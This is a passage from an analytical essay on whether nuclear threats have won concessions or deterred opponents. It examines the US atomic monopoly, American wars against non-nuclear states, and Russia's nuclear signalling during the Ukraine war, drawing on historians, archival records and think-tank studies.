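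The moral objection may have been enough for Truman, but the military objection was strong on its own. The United States had nine bombs in 1946. By 1949 it had many more but was about to lose its monopoly, and Harmon's committee still did not expect the planned attack to force a surrender.

American leaders also did not know how soon their monopoly would end. According to Holloway, the Soviet test came twenty months behind the Soviet government's own schedule, yet several years before the CIA thought it likely. Asterisk's essay *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the test as a surprise even to people who had basically predicted it correctly. A government that expects its lead to last for years has little reason to risk starting a war now.

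### Why the monopoly won so little

One explanation is that the United States had too few weapons, and that Stalin knew it. According to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the bomb project, allowed the Soviet Union to learn how small the arsenal was. Most American legislators knew less about its size. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

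But Stalin still feared the small American arsenal. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff worried about what ten or fifteen bombs could do to the major cities. In 1950 Stalin said that a few could destroy Moscow. Avey explains why the Soviets acted boldly despite this fear. Stalin did not expect a sudden American attack, because the bombs could not win a war by themselves, but he did expect the United States to use them if war broke out for some other reason. He could therefore refuse American demands quite safely, as long as he did not start a war.

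Another explanation is that the American government was unwilling to use the bomb for coercion. According to the Carnegie Corporation's account, the government had no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Truman hoped at first for international control of atomic energy and kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime. He did not approve formal guidance on their use until September 1948. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), an official history, reports that the decision to build a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947 and that tight budgets then slowed the work. Truman did tell his defence secretary that he would use the bomb again if he had to, but he had no demand on the Soviet Union that he thought worth a nuclear war.

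The bomb may also have frightened Stalin while making him less cooperative. In 1946 he said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. But he had already told his scientists privately that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power, and two weeks after the bombing he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Soviet diplomats campaigned to ban nuclear weapons, partly to discourage the United States from using them. If Stalin refused concessions because he feared that yielding once would bring more demands, the monopoly may have made some negotiations harder for the United States.

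These explanations are compatible, but the small arsenal and the exposed position of Western Europe seem the most important because they help explain why Truman was unwilling to threaten. Stalin's show of indifference explains why vaguer pressure failed. The United States never issued an explicit ultimatum, so we don't know what one would have achieved. The monopoly years are good evidence that possessing nuclear weapons alone won few concessions from a strong and determined rival.

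### Did the bomb restrain Stalin?

Historians who think the bomb mattered generally make modest claims about its effect. Holloway concludes that it made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise. Avey largely agrees, and rejects the claim that the monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks. He thinks that claim confuses stubbornness in negotiations with willingness to escalate. The distinction fits the record well, since Stalin was obstinate about Germany and Eastern Europe but backed away from Hokkaido, the Turkish straits and finally Berlin.

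The evidence that the bomb restrained Stalin is still circumstantial. Few Soviet documents from the period are available, and some of the best quotations come from memoirs or recollections years later. Stalin also had other reasons to avoid war. The Soviet Union was recovering from the German invasion, it lacked an ocean-going navy and a strategic air force, and the American economy was much larger. Gromyko's memory of the General Staff's alarm shows that the bomb added to these worries, but not how much.

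Holloway argues that the monopoly also gave Americans the confidence to make security commitments, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which bound them to defend Western Europe. This was a substantial strategic gain, but it was a gain in deterrence, so it would not appear in any count of Soviet concessions.

If fear of the bomb was Stalin's main reason for caution, he should have become bolder after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. In January 1950 he did agree to support a North Korean attack on the South, which he had opposed only months earlier. But Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to that decision than the test. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for its second and third bombs, so the nuclear balance had hardly changed.

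## American wars against non-nuclear states

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs. Neither North Korea nor China, which joined the war that autumn, had any. The fighting ended three years later with the two sides close to where they had started. The United States has since fought several other wars against states without nuclear weapons. It did not use nuclear weapons in any of these wars, so they cannot have been decisive on the battlefield, but it is harder to say whether they helped at all.

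| War | American aim | Nuclear use studied or hinted at | Why the United States held back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | Defend the South and, for a time, unite the country | Plans throughout; bombs sent to the Pacific in 1951 | Doubts about effectiveness; fear of Soviet retaliation and of losing allies | Armistice near the old border |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Keep South Vietnam independent | Studies and plans; Nixon's alert of 1969 | Poor targets; fear of a wider war | Withdrawal; the North won in 1975 |
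| Iraq, 1991 | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Pentagon study; veiled warning over chemical weapons | Conventional forces were enough | Iraq expelled in six weeks |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Make Serbia withdraw its forces | None known | Conventional bombing was enough | Serbia withdrew after 78 days |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Destroy al Qaeda and remove the Taliban | Officials declined to rule it out | Few suitable targets; conventional forces were enough | Taliban fell in 2001 and returned in 2021 |
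| Iraq, 2003–11 | Overthrow Saddam Hussein | Warning against chemical or biological attack | Conventional forces were enough | Government fell in three weeks; a long insurgency followed |

In the 1991 Gulf War, the 1999 Kosovo war and the opening months of the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States could achieve its aims with conventional weapons. Before the 1991 war, Colin Powell, then the country's senior military officer, ordered a study of a nuclear option against Iraq's army. He later wrote that badly damaging one armoured division dispersed in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

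When conventional forces were not enough, nuclear weapons usually could not have solved the problem either. In the mid-1960s, four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the enemy's small, scattered units in Vietnam made poor nuclear targets. They also warned that American bases there would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. In 1968 General William Westmoreland prepared to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case the besieged base at Khe Sanh was about to fall, but President Johnson stopped the plan. The insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan offered even fewer targets.

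### Why the United States did not use the bomb in Korea

Korea looks like the best opportunity of the six. The enemy had large armies in the field, and the United States could not defeat them without greater sacrifice than it was willing to make. More than 36,000 American soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*.

Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988) shows that American officials repeatedly considered whether to use atomic weapons. On the first evening of the war, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. The air force chief said they could if they used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff set aside a suggestion to put atomic weapons at the disposal of General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. They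 doubted his judgment, gave priority to Europe and did not want to use the weapons where they might not be decisive.

Truman went furthest in April 1951, when he sent atomic bombs and bombers across the Pacific. They returned in late June, just before a Soviet speech at the United Nations opened the way to armistice talks. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later hinted to the British foreign secretary that the threat of a wider war had produced the talks. But the speech surprised Truman and his advisers, and Chinese leaders may not have known that the bombers carried nuclear weapons. Dingman thinks it much more likely that China went on the defensive because two of its ground offensives had failed.

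### Eisenhower and Dulles's claim

The better-known claim is that nuclear threats under President Eisenhower helped end the war. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told *Life* magazine in January 1956 that he had given China an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons unless the talks made rapid progress. He called it "a pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked. Eisenhower later told President Johnson that he had sent such a warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister. The National Park Service (2024) still tells a version of the story.

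Records from the time show a much milder warning. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Dulles (1953) recorded telling Nehru in New Delhi that May that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", which might extend the area of conflict. Dulles assumed that Nehru would relay this. But he did not mention nuclear weapons, and he said that only crazy people could think the United States wanted to prolong the war. When Nehru raised the subject again the next day, Dulles did not pursue it. According to Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Nehru denied passing the message on.

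The State Department looked into Eisenhower's account in 1965. Read (1965), an official there, reported finding no documents that supported it in such specific terms. He found only signals to Nehru and to Soviet Foreign Minister Molotov that they might conceivably have taken as the warning Eisenhower described. On May 28, 1953, the American ambassador in Moscow, under instructions to avoid any hint of a threat, had told Molotov that a failure of the talks would create a situation Washington sincerely wanted to avoid.

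Eisenhower's government had a nuclear plan for the Korean War but was a long way from carrying it out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) describes a briefing on May 20, the day before Dulles, who was already abroad, first spoke to Nehru. The Joint Chiefs thought that winning would mean extending the war beyond Korea and using the atomic bomb. Eisenhower worried most that Soviet aircraft might attack Japan's almost defenceless cities. The council adopted the plan only as a general guide, in case the United States had to do more. Dingman reports that the plan needed a year of preparation. The Joint Chiefs had also refused in February to send atomic bombs back across the Pacific, and had concealed from their commander that there were no complete weapons near him.

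The strongest evidence against the claim is the order of events. Stalin died early in March 1953. On March 19 the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) approved letters urging Mao and the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, to settle the question of prisoners of war, the last obstacle to an armistice. It proposed that prisoners who did not want to go home should go to a neutral country. On March 30 Zhou Enlai publicly offered to negotiate a settlement, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his statement records. Dulles did not speak to Nehru until seven weeks later, so their conversation cannot have caused this change of policy.

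Fear of a wider war may still have played some part. The Soviet letter accused the United States of being ready to broaden the war, but this was also standard Soviet propaganda, and the letter did not mention atomic weapons. A few days after the ambassador saw Molotov, the communist negotiators accepted some of the remaining American terms and began to bargain over others. The warnings might therefore have shortened the last weeks of bargaining, a much smaller effect than Dulles claimed. Downes and Glaser reject the case because none of the accounts of how the threat reached China is convincing.

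### The warning to Iraq in 1991

The warning to Iraq is a more plausible example of a useful nuclear threat. Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them in its war with Iran. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that he would pay a terrible price if he used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oilfields or sponsored terrorism against the coalition. Secretary of State James Baker repeated the warning to Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with tactical nuclear weapons, although Bush had privately decided against using them.

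Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekeus, the head of the United Nations weapons inspectors, that Iraq had held back because it feared nuclear retaliation. His statement is the best evidence that the American nuclear arsenal was useful in any of the six wars.

However, Baker had also threatened to remove the Iraqi government, and Saddam may have feared that more. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that Iraq had not used the weapons because the war did not threaten its sovereignty. The weapons would also have been hard to use, because coalition troops had protective equipment and the bombing had badly disrupted Iraq's command. Aziz had reason to prefer the nuclear explanation, since it was less embarrassing than admitting that Iraq's army could not have used the weapons effectively.

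The burning of Kuwait's oilfields also makes it harder to credit Bush's letter with deterring a chemical attack. The letter gave the same warning about both, yet Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells as they retreated. Saddam may plausibly have thought that only a chemical attack would bring nuclear retaliation, but if so, the spoken warning in Geneva mattered more than the letter.

Even if the warning worked, it was deterrence, since Iraq could comply by leaving its chemical shells in storage. It did nothing to get Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The bluff was also risky because, as Sagan has argued, such threats can trap the leader who makes them. If Iraq had used chemical weapons, Bush would have had to choose between a nuclear attack he did not want and showing later enemies that his threat was empty. His son's government gave a similar warning before the 2003 war, but by then Iraq had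 no chemical weapons ready to use, so its not using them is no evidence that the warning worked.

### Why non-nuclear states fight anyway

Avey's study of Stalin and the American monopoly is part of *Tempting Fate*, his larger work on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. He counts sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between two non-nuclear states. According to a standard list of wars, the non-nuclear side started half of the sixteen. In crises that one state clearly triggered, that state was the non-nuclear one about 61 percent of the time.

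These totals show that nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent war, but not that they deter nothing. Most pairs of states have no nuclear weapons on either side, so nineteen wars among them is a much lower rate than sixteen wars involving a handful of nuclear states. But those few include the United States and the Soviet Union, which had disputes all over the world, so we can't tell from the totals how many wars there would have been without the bomb.

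Avey argues that non-nuclear governments take their opponent's nuclear weapons into account and fight in a way that makes a nuclear attack unattractive. A nuclear strike would harm the attacker in much the same ways that Sechser and Fuhrmann describe, and the weaker side can increase that harm, for example by seeking other governments' support. The weaker side can also reduce the benefit of a strike by never putting the nuclear state in serious danger. In the border valley example, A would lose 60 by launching a nuclear strike, so B can safely fight over a valley worth 10 to A, but not march on A's capital, which is worth 100.

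Avey's argument implies that a non-nuclear state with a strong army has to be more careful than one with a weak army, because it could do enough damage to make a nuclear strike worthwhile. Avey therefore expects wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states mostly when the nuclear state is also much stronger in conventional forces.

The American wars fit Avey's theory well. Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban could refuse American demands partly because they posed so little danger to the United States itself. American troops suffered their worst defeats by an enemy army in Korea, and Truman made his most serious nuclear deployment while that army still threatened them. But the American record is an easy test of the theory, because no non-nuclear state could have invaded the United States. Every opponent therefore stayed below that level of threat, whether or not it was trying to.

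The alternative explanation is the nuclear taboo, which might make opponents confident that no one would dare to use the weapons. Avey thinks this is incomplete, because leaders who relied on the taboo would have no reason to worry about nuclear weapons or limit their own operations, and his case studies show leaders doing both. He accepts that international condemnation is one of the things these leaders count on to discourage nuclear use.

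If he is right, nuclear weapons limited how far opponents dared to go in these wars. But he studies only disputes in which the non-nuclear state had already decided to challenge or resist, so his evidence cannot show how often nuclear weapons deterred a government from doing so. The U.S. arsenal may also have discouraged other powers from intervening, though it did not keep China out of the Korean War.

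### Nuclear weapons or strength in general?

Sechser notes that American operations against Afghanistan, Serbia, Libya, Syria and Iraq (twice) all resulted at least partly from failed compellent threats. The United States could defeat each target's forces without nuclear weapons, so the failures may be better evidence about powerful states than about nuclear ones.

Sechser's own explanation, in his 2010 article "Goliath's Curse", starts from the fear of further demands that Schelling described. A powerful state cannot easily promise to stop at one demand, so a target may fight a war it expects to lose in order to earn a reputation for resisting.

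Suppose A demands a strip of B's land worth 10, and B would lose 15 in a war if A is weak and 30 if A is strong. If this were the only demand, B should concede to either. But suppose a weak A can make only one demand, while B expects a strong A to make three more like it. Conceding to the strong A would then lose B 40 in total, so B does better to fight, provided that fighting ends the demands. The strong A's demand fails even though war with it would be twice as bad for B. It would succeed if A could guarantee that it would never make another.

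This fits the pattern in Sechser's data, where challengers that outspent their targets succeeded less often than those that did not. It also suggests why the bomb might not help. If a nuclear threat is hard to believe, it does little to make refusing seem more dangerous, and a nuclear state with strong conventional forces can already return with further demands. But other explanations fit the same pattern. The political scientist Phil Haun, for instance, thinks the United States asks for too much, often demanding that the target change its government or give up valuable home territory.

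Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a different explanation in her 2016 book, *Cheap Threats*. Towards the end of the Cold War, the United States began to reduce the burden of war by replacing the draft with volunteers, hiring contractors, using precision weapons and drones, and borrowing instead of raising taxes. She argues that a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out does not show how much the United States cares, so targets expect it to bomb briefly and then leave.

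Her main statistical evidence is that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser objects that these rates rest on 19 cases, with six successes in eleven during the Cold War and two in eight afterwards. His test gives a p-value of 0.198, too high to rule out chance. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.35.

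Sechser also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. One is the supposed nuclear threat to China in 1953. Another is the American naval deployment during Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970, which he says aimed to deter the Soviet Union. Syria's tanks stopped because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. The third is the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, after which North Vietnam signed an agreement virtually identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, nearly the same as the post-Cold War rate. Sechser admits all three cases are ambiguous, but a theory that depends on them has very little support.

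Her reasoning also has a gap. If using force were a light burden for the United States, targets should expect it to keep using force until it won. Sechser thinks they doubt American threats because a long ground war would still be a heavy burden. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, did not have to guess. On this view, the United States has clearly signaled the limits of its commitment.

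A challenger shows that it is serious by accepting a burden in advance, such as moving an army to the border. A burden it would bear only if it carried out the threat gives it a reason not to. Most of the burden of a nuclear strike is of the second kind, so Chamberlain's argument doesn't imply that nuclear threats should work well. A conventional threat that is easy to carry out can be weak evidence of resolve, but a nuclear threat is even harder to believe.

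### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

The 2025 conflict with Iran repeated much of this pattern. President Trump demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Iran refused, and Israel attacked it on June 13. Trump then called for Iran's unconditional surrender, and on June 22 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites with the largest conventional bombs in the arsenal. Iran still did not agree to end enrichment. It fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving advance notice, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Avey would expect this kind of limited response from a state that wanted to fight back without provoking something much worse.

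President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela stayed in office despite months of American threats and a large naval build-up. On January 3, 2026, conventional American forces raided Caracas, captured him and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and began to cooperate with Washington on oil. The raid may have made American threats more believable to her, but nuclear weapons had no visible part in it.

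On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a far larger attack on Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran did not surrender. It attacked Israel, American bases and neighbouring Gulf states, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Iran's government was still in place when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

The ceasefire came after a threat that some people took to be nuclear. On April 7, with a deadline approaching for Iran to reopen the strait, Trump warned that a whole civilisation would die that night. The targets he had named were power plants and bridges, and the White House rejected suggestions that officials had hinted at nuclear weapons. The two countries announced a two-week ceasefire that evening. Iran had by then endured more than five weeks of bombing and faced a specific threat to its electricity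 supply, so there is little reason to attribute the ceasefire to fear of a nuclear attack.

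## Russia's nuclear threats in the war against Ukraine

Downes and Glaser's list of nuclear threats ends in 2002, but they name the war in Ukraine as a reason the subject is urgent. Russia invaded in February 2022. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it gets arms, money and intelligence from states that do, above all the United States, Britain and France. Russia's threats have therefore been aimed both at Ukraine, which could stop fighting or give up land, and at its backers, which could stay out of the war or send less aid. A threat that fails with Ukraine can still work on its backers.

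The number of Russian nuclear threats is disputed. Perkovich cites the broadcaster Voice of America's count of 135 between the invasion and December 2024, but thinks only one deserved to be taken seriously. He judges a statement by whether the speaker can order a launch, whether there is a clear demand, whether Russia's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether Russia would have to act at once. He also looks for physical preparations for nuclear use. In nearly all the reported cases, Western officials said they had seen none.

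Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) describes a record of more than 400 Russian and Western statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Most of the Russian signals warned that the war might get out of control rather than threatening nuclear use outright. Horovitz and Smetana, in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, liken such warnings to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. They acknowledge that their coding is subjective and that the record omits private messages unless journalists later revealed them, so it may lack some of the clearest threats.

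| Date | Russian signal | Addressed to | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 24, 2022 | Putin warns of unprecedented consequences | Outside states | Do not interfere | No Western troops, but arms and sanctions |
| Feb 27, 2022 | Nuclear alert order | NATO governments | None stated | Sanctions stayed |
| Sep 21, 2022 | Putin promises to use all weapons to protect Russian territory | Ukraine and the West | Respect the coming annexations | Ukraine kept advancing |
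| Mar 2023 | Nuclear weapons for Belarus | NATO | None clear | Britain and France sent longer-range missiles |
| May 2024 | Exercise with short-range nuclear weapons | Mainly France and Britain | No Western troops; no strikes on Russia with Western arms | No troops, but the US allowed limited strikes |
| Sep–Nov 2024 | Broader nuclear doctrine | The US, Britain and France | Do not let Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia | The US allowed it |
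| Oct 2025 | Missile tests | The United States | None stated | Trump ordered American tests |
| May 2026 | Missile test and large nuclear exercise | Ukraine and the West | None stated | Ukraine kept striking deep into Russia |
| Sep–Nov 2026 | Statements by Dmitry Medvedev | Ukraine and the West | End the war on Russia's terms | Talks without agreement |

### The invasion and the alert

As the invasion began, Putin said that anyone who interfered would face "consequences that you have never faced in your history". Horovitz and Smetana class this as a coercive signal because the threat was conditional. It was a deterrent threat, since other states could comply by staying out.

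Three days later, Putin ordered a "special combat duty regime" for Russia's deterrence forces, this time without saying what Western governments had to do to end it. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that he blamed aggressive statements by NATO leaders and unfriendly economic measures. Western governments had just agreed to freeze his assets and cut some Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments system, according to DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022). The next day his defence minister reported that the forces' command posts were working with reinforced shifts (The Express Tribune, *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert*, 2022), which is a small step compared with moving warheads.

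According to Perkovich, President Emmanuel Macron also responded by sending two more missile submarines to sea in March, so that three of France's four were on patrol. He did not announce the deployment, but he meant the Russians to notice it.

### The annexations of autumn 2022

By mid-September 2022 Ukraine had routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region. *Putin Orders Partial Military Mobilization Amid Setbacks In Ukraine* (2022) reports that occupation authorities in four other regions announced votes on joining Russia, and that Putin called up reservists in a speech the next day. He complained that Western politicians were discussing long-range weapons for Ukraine and said Russia would "make use of all weapon systems available to us" to protect its territorial integrity. "This is not a bluff," he added. On September 30 he declared the four regions part of Russia.

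Ukraine still held much of this land, including the city of Zaporizhzhia. In areas Russia occupied, the threat was deterrent, because Ukraine could comply by halting its advance. In areas Ukraine held, it could respect the new border only by withdrawing, so the threat was compellent if Putin meant it literally.

Ukraine did neither. It took the town of Lyman, in one of the annexed regions, the day after the ceremony. On October 27 Putin played down his earlier words, saying that Russia had only hinted at nuclear use in response to Western leaders' statements and did not need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, the capital of another annexed region.

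### How great was the danger?

American intelligence agencies told President Biden that autumn that the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons was up to 50 percent, but only if Russian lines collapsed. According to Perkovich, the estimate also assumed that Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. If the agencies had put the chance of such a collapse at one in five, to take an invented number, the overall risk would have been about one in ten.

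Biden was alarmed enough to say publicly on October 6 that Putin was not joking about nuclear weapons, because the Russian army was "significantly underperforming" (quoted in *Deter and Divide*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS). Biden's spokeswoman said the next day that there were no signs of imminent use. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that the risk had been genuine, though he had never thought it should intimidate the United States unnecessarily.

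Other analysts were less alarmed. In *Russia's catch-all nuclear rhetoric in its war against Ukraine* (October 2022), Horovitz and Arndt found Russia's approach careful and thought nuclear escalation unlikely unless the war severely endangered the regime's survival. The historian Lawrence Freedman argued that Putin would reserve nuclear weapons for a threat to the state's existence, according to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*. These analysts accepted, as the American estimate did, that a bad enough defeat could lead to nuclear use. The disagreement was over whether losing southern Ukraine, or even Crimea, would be bad enough.

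The evidence for the American view is hard to check because the details remain secret. It included intercepted Russian military communications, which officers could have staged if they expected foreign agencies to listen. Perkovich has heard vague suggestions that it also included possible preparations of short-range nuclear weapons. The condition attached to the estimate was never met, since the Russian army left Kherson in good order and kept Crimea, so Russia's restraint doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

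It is equally hard to say what calmed the crisis. The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences but avoided nuclear threats of its own, and other governments, including China's, spoke against nuclear use. A CSIS brief based on nearly 450 public statements finds that Russian officials raised their threats after battlefield setbacks and sometimes responded to outside pressure. Putin may have softened his tone because of the Western warnings, the success of the retreat, or both.

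### Belarus, the new doctrine and later signals

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, its ally on Ukraine's northern border. He cited a British plan to send Ukraine depleted-uranium shells, which are not nuclear weapons. The announcement did not stop Britain from sending the shells. In June Putin said that the first warheads had arrived in Belarus. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) list Belarus among nine countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe, and Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko's Nuclear Blackmail* treats the deployment as part of a joint campaign of pressure. The deployment made little military difference, because Russia could already reach the same targets from its own territory.

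Russia's 2024 change of doctrine came with a clearer demand, that Western governments not let Ukraine fire the long-range missiles they supplied into Russia. In September 2024, Putin warned that allowing this would put NATO at war with Russia. Two weeks later, on September 25, he described a broader nuclear doctrine. Since 2020 the doctrine had provided for a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the state's existence was at risk. The new version covered critical threats to Russia's sovereignty and treated an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Biden allowed the strikes in mid-November. Putin signed the new doctrine on November 19, the day Ukraine first used the permission. Two days later Russia hit the city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this strike.

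Russia attached no demand to most of its nuclear signals in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 Putin announced missile tests just after the United States had sanctioned Russia's largest oil companies. President Trump called the tests inappropriate and told the Pentagon to resume its own testing, according to *Russia's Nuclear Signaling* (2025), an article in the student journal Carolina Political Review.

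Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, describe a similar sequence in May 2026. Russia held its Victory Day parade without military vehicles because of the danger from Ukrainian drones, and three days later it tested the Sarmat, a new intercontinental missile. Hundreds of drones struck Moscow on May 17, and two days later Russia began a sudden nuclear exercise with 64,000 troops. Matlé and Rácz thought nuclear use unlikely, partly because Russia had not pulled its troops back from the front. They also note that preparations for the Sarmat test had been visible since March, so only the publicity around it could have been a response to events. Two cases in a month are weak evidence of a pattern, but they fit the CSIS finding about setbacks.

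Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the most explicit statements. In September 2026 he said that Russia might use nuclear weapons to end the war on its own terms, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *Medvedev avertizează Occidentul asupra unui Al Treilea Război Mondial*. That is a compellent threat if taken at face value. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wrote in November that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. But Medvedev cannot order a launch, and in the same article he said that Russia had found no need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to Metbuat.az's *Rusiya Qərbi nüvə zərbəsi ilə hədələdi*.

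### Did Ukraine yield?

Ukraine has lost land to the Russian army, but it has made no territorial concession that anyone can trace to a nuclear threat. It kept attacking in regions that Putin had promised to defend with every weapon, and it later extended the fighting into Russia.

The border valley example helps explain why. B should give up the valley if the risk of nuclear attack is above about 9 percent, but that threshold rises to 50 percent if yielding would be as bad for B as the attack. Ukraine's leaders believed they were fighting for the country's existence, so resisting could be the better choice even at a substantial risk of attack.

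The war is fairly good evidence against nuclear compellence, because Russia had a nuclear monopoly over Ukraine, a great deal at stake and, in autumn 2022, an army in retreat. Skeptics, as well as Downes and Glaser, think these are among the conditions under which a nuclear threat might work. But Putin never gave Ukraine an ultimatum with a deadline, so the war has not tested a clear nuclear demand.

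### Did Western governments hold back?

No NATO government sent forces to fight Russia, and NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. In October 2022 Horovitz and Arndt concluded that Russia's threats had created a "sanctuary" against foreign military involvement, a red line that the West had neither crossed nor questioned. Macron questioned it in February 2024, when he declined to rule out sending troops, but no other major ally supported him.

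It is less clear that the threats themselves kept Western troops out of the fighting. In December 2021, more than two months before Putin's warning, Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. He explained that Americans and Russians shooting at each other would mean a world war. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably mattered to that decision, since the United States has fought several states without nuclear weapons over much less, but Biden knew about the arsenal before Putin's warning. The threats may have hardened opposition to sending troops, particularly among European governments and voters.

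How well Russia's threats worked against Western arms supplies depends on the comparison used. Russia failed to stop the flow of arms, and Horovitz and Arndt call its attempt to dissuade the West from aid and sanctions rather unsuccessful. Idarand (2025), in *For as Long as It Works*, a study from an Estonian think tank, compares Western aid with what governments might have sent without fear of escalation. He concludes that the threats partly worked, because the West set red lines for itself and hesitated over its support, which harmed Ukraine.

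There is direct evidence of such hesitation. In July 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended the refusal to send ATACMS, an American missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, by saying that the United States did not want to head towards a third world war. Ukraine received a shorter-range version in October 2023, but the United States did not let it fire ATACMS into Russia until November 2024. Western tanks arrived in early 2023 and the first F-16 fighters in summer 2024.

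Low stocks of some weapons, the need to train pilots, and the Pentagon's doubts that certain systems were worth their price also delayed deliveries to Ukraine. The record supports the claim that fear of nuclear escalation slowed some deliveries, but it does not show how many months that fear added or whether earlier deliveries would have changed the front line.

### Kursk and the bombers

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and occupied roughly a thousand square kilometres. Putin's 2022 promise to protect Russian territory applied more clearly to Kursk than to the annexed regions, since nobody disputes that Kursk is Russian. Russia responded with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean troops, and took until spring 2025 to push the Ukrainians out.

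On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack airfields deep inside Russia and damaged several strategic bombers. Russia was using such bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of its nuclear forces. Russia's doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

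Both operations show that a non-nuclear state can attack a nuclear state's territory without a nuclear reply, even when that state's leader has made general nuclear threats. Russia may still have a real red line, because Ukraine never came close to threatening Moscow or the regime, and Russia's submarines and land-based missiles could still have destroyed any country after the attack on the bombers. In terms of Avey's theory, Ukraine raised the stakes for Russia but kept them well below the point at which a nuclear strike would make sense. A nuclear strike in Kursk would also have hit Russian land.

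Russian officials have since tried to use these attacks to justify later threats. In 2026, Medvedev named Kursk among the acts that could one day set off a third world war, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *Rusya, Ukrayna ve NATO'yu nükleer saldırı düzenlemekle tehdit etti*. Such a threat is hard to make credible two years after Ukraine crossed that line.

### Did the threats wear out?

Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russian threats limited American aid under Biden but no longer worked by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate Trump. Decisions about military aid broadly fit this account. Steps that looked dangerous in 2022 became routine, and the United States allowed Ukraine to make long-range strikes into Russia less than two months after Putin announced a new nuclear doctrine.

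Repetition may not be the main reason the threats became less effective. Each time Western governments took a step, they also saw that Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and they might have learned this without any threats. They moved in small steps, which made each one safer and slowed the whole process. Trump's indifference to the threats is also poor evidence of their effect, since he had less interest than Biden in supporting Ukraine and less reason to worry that his support would start a war.

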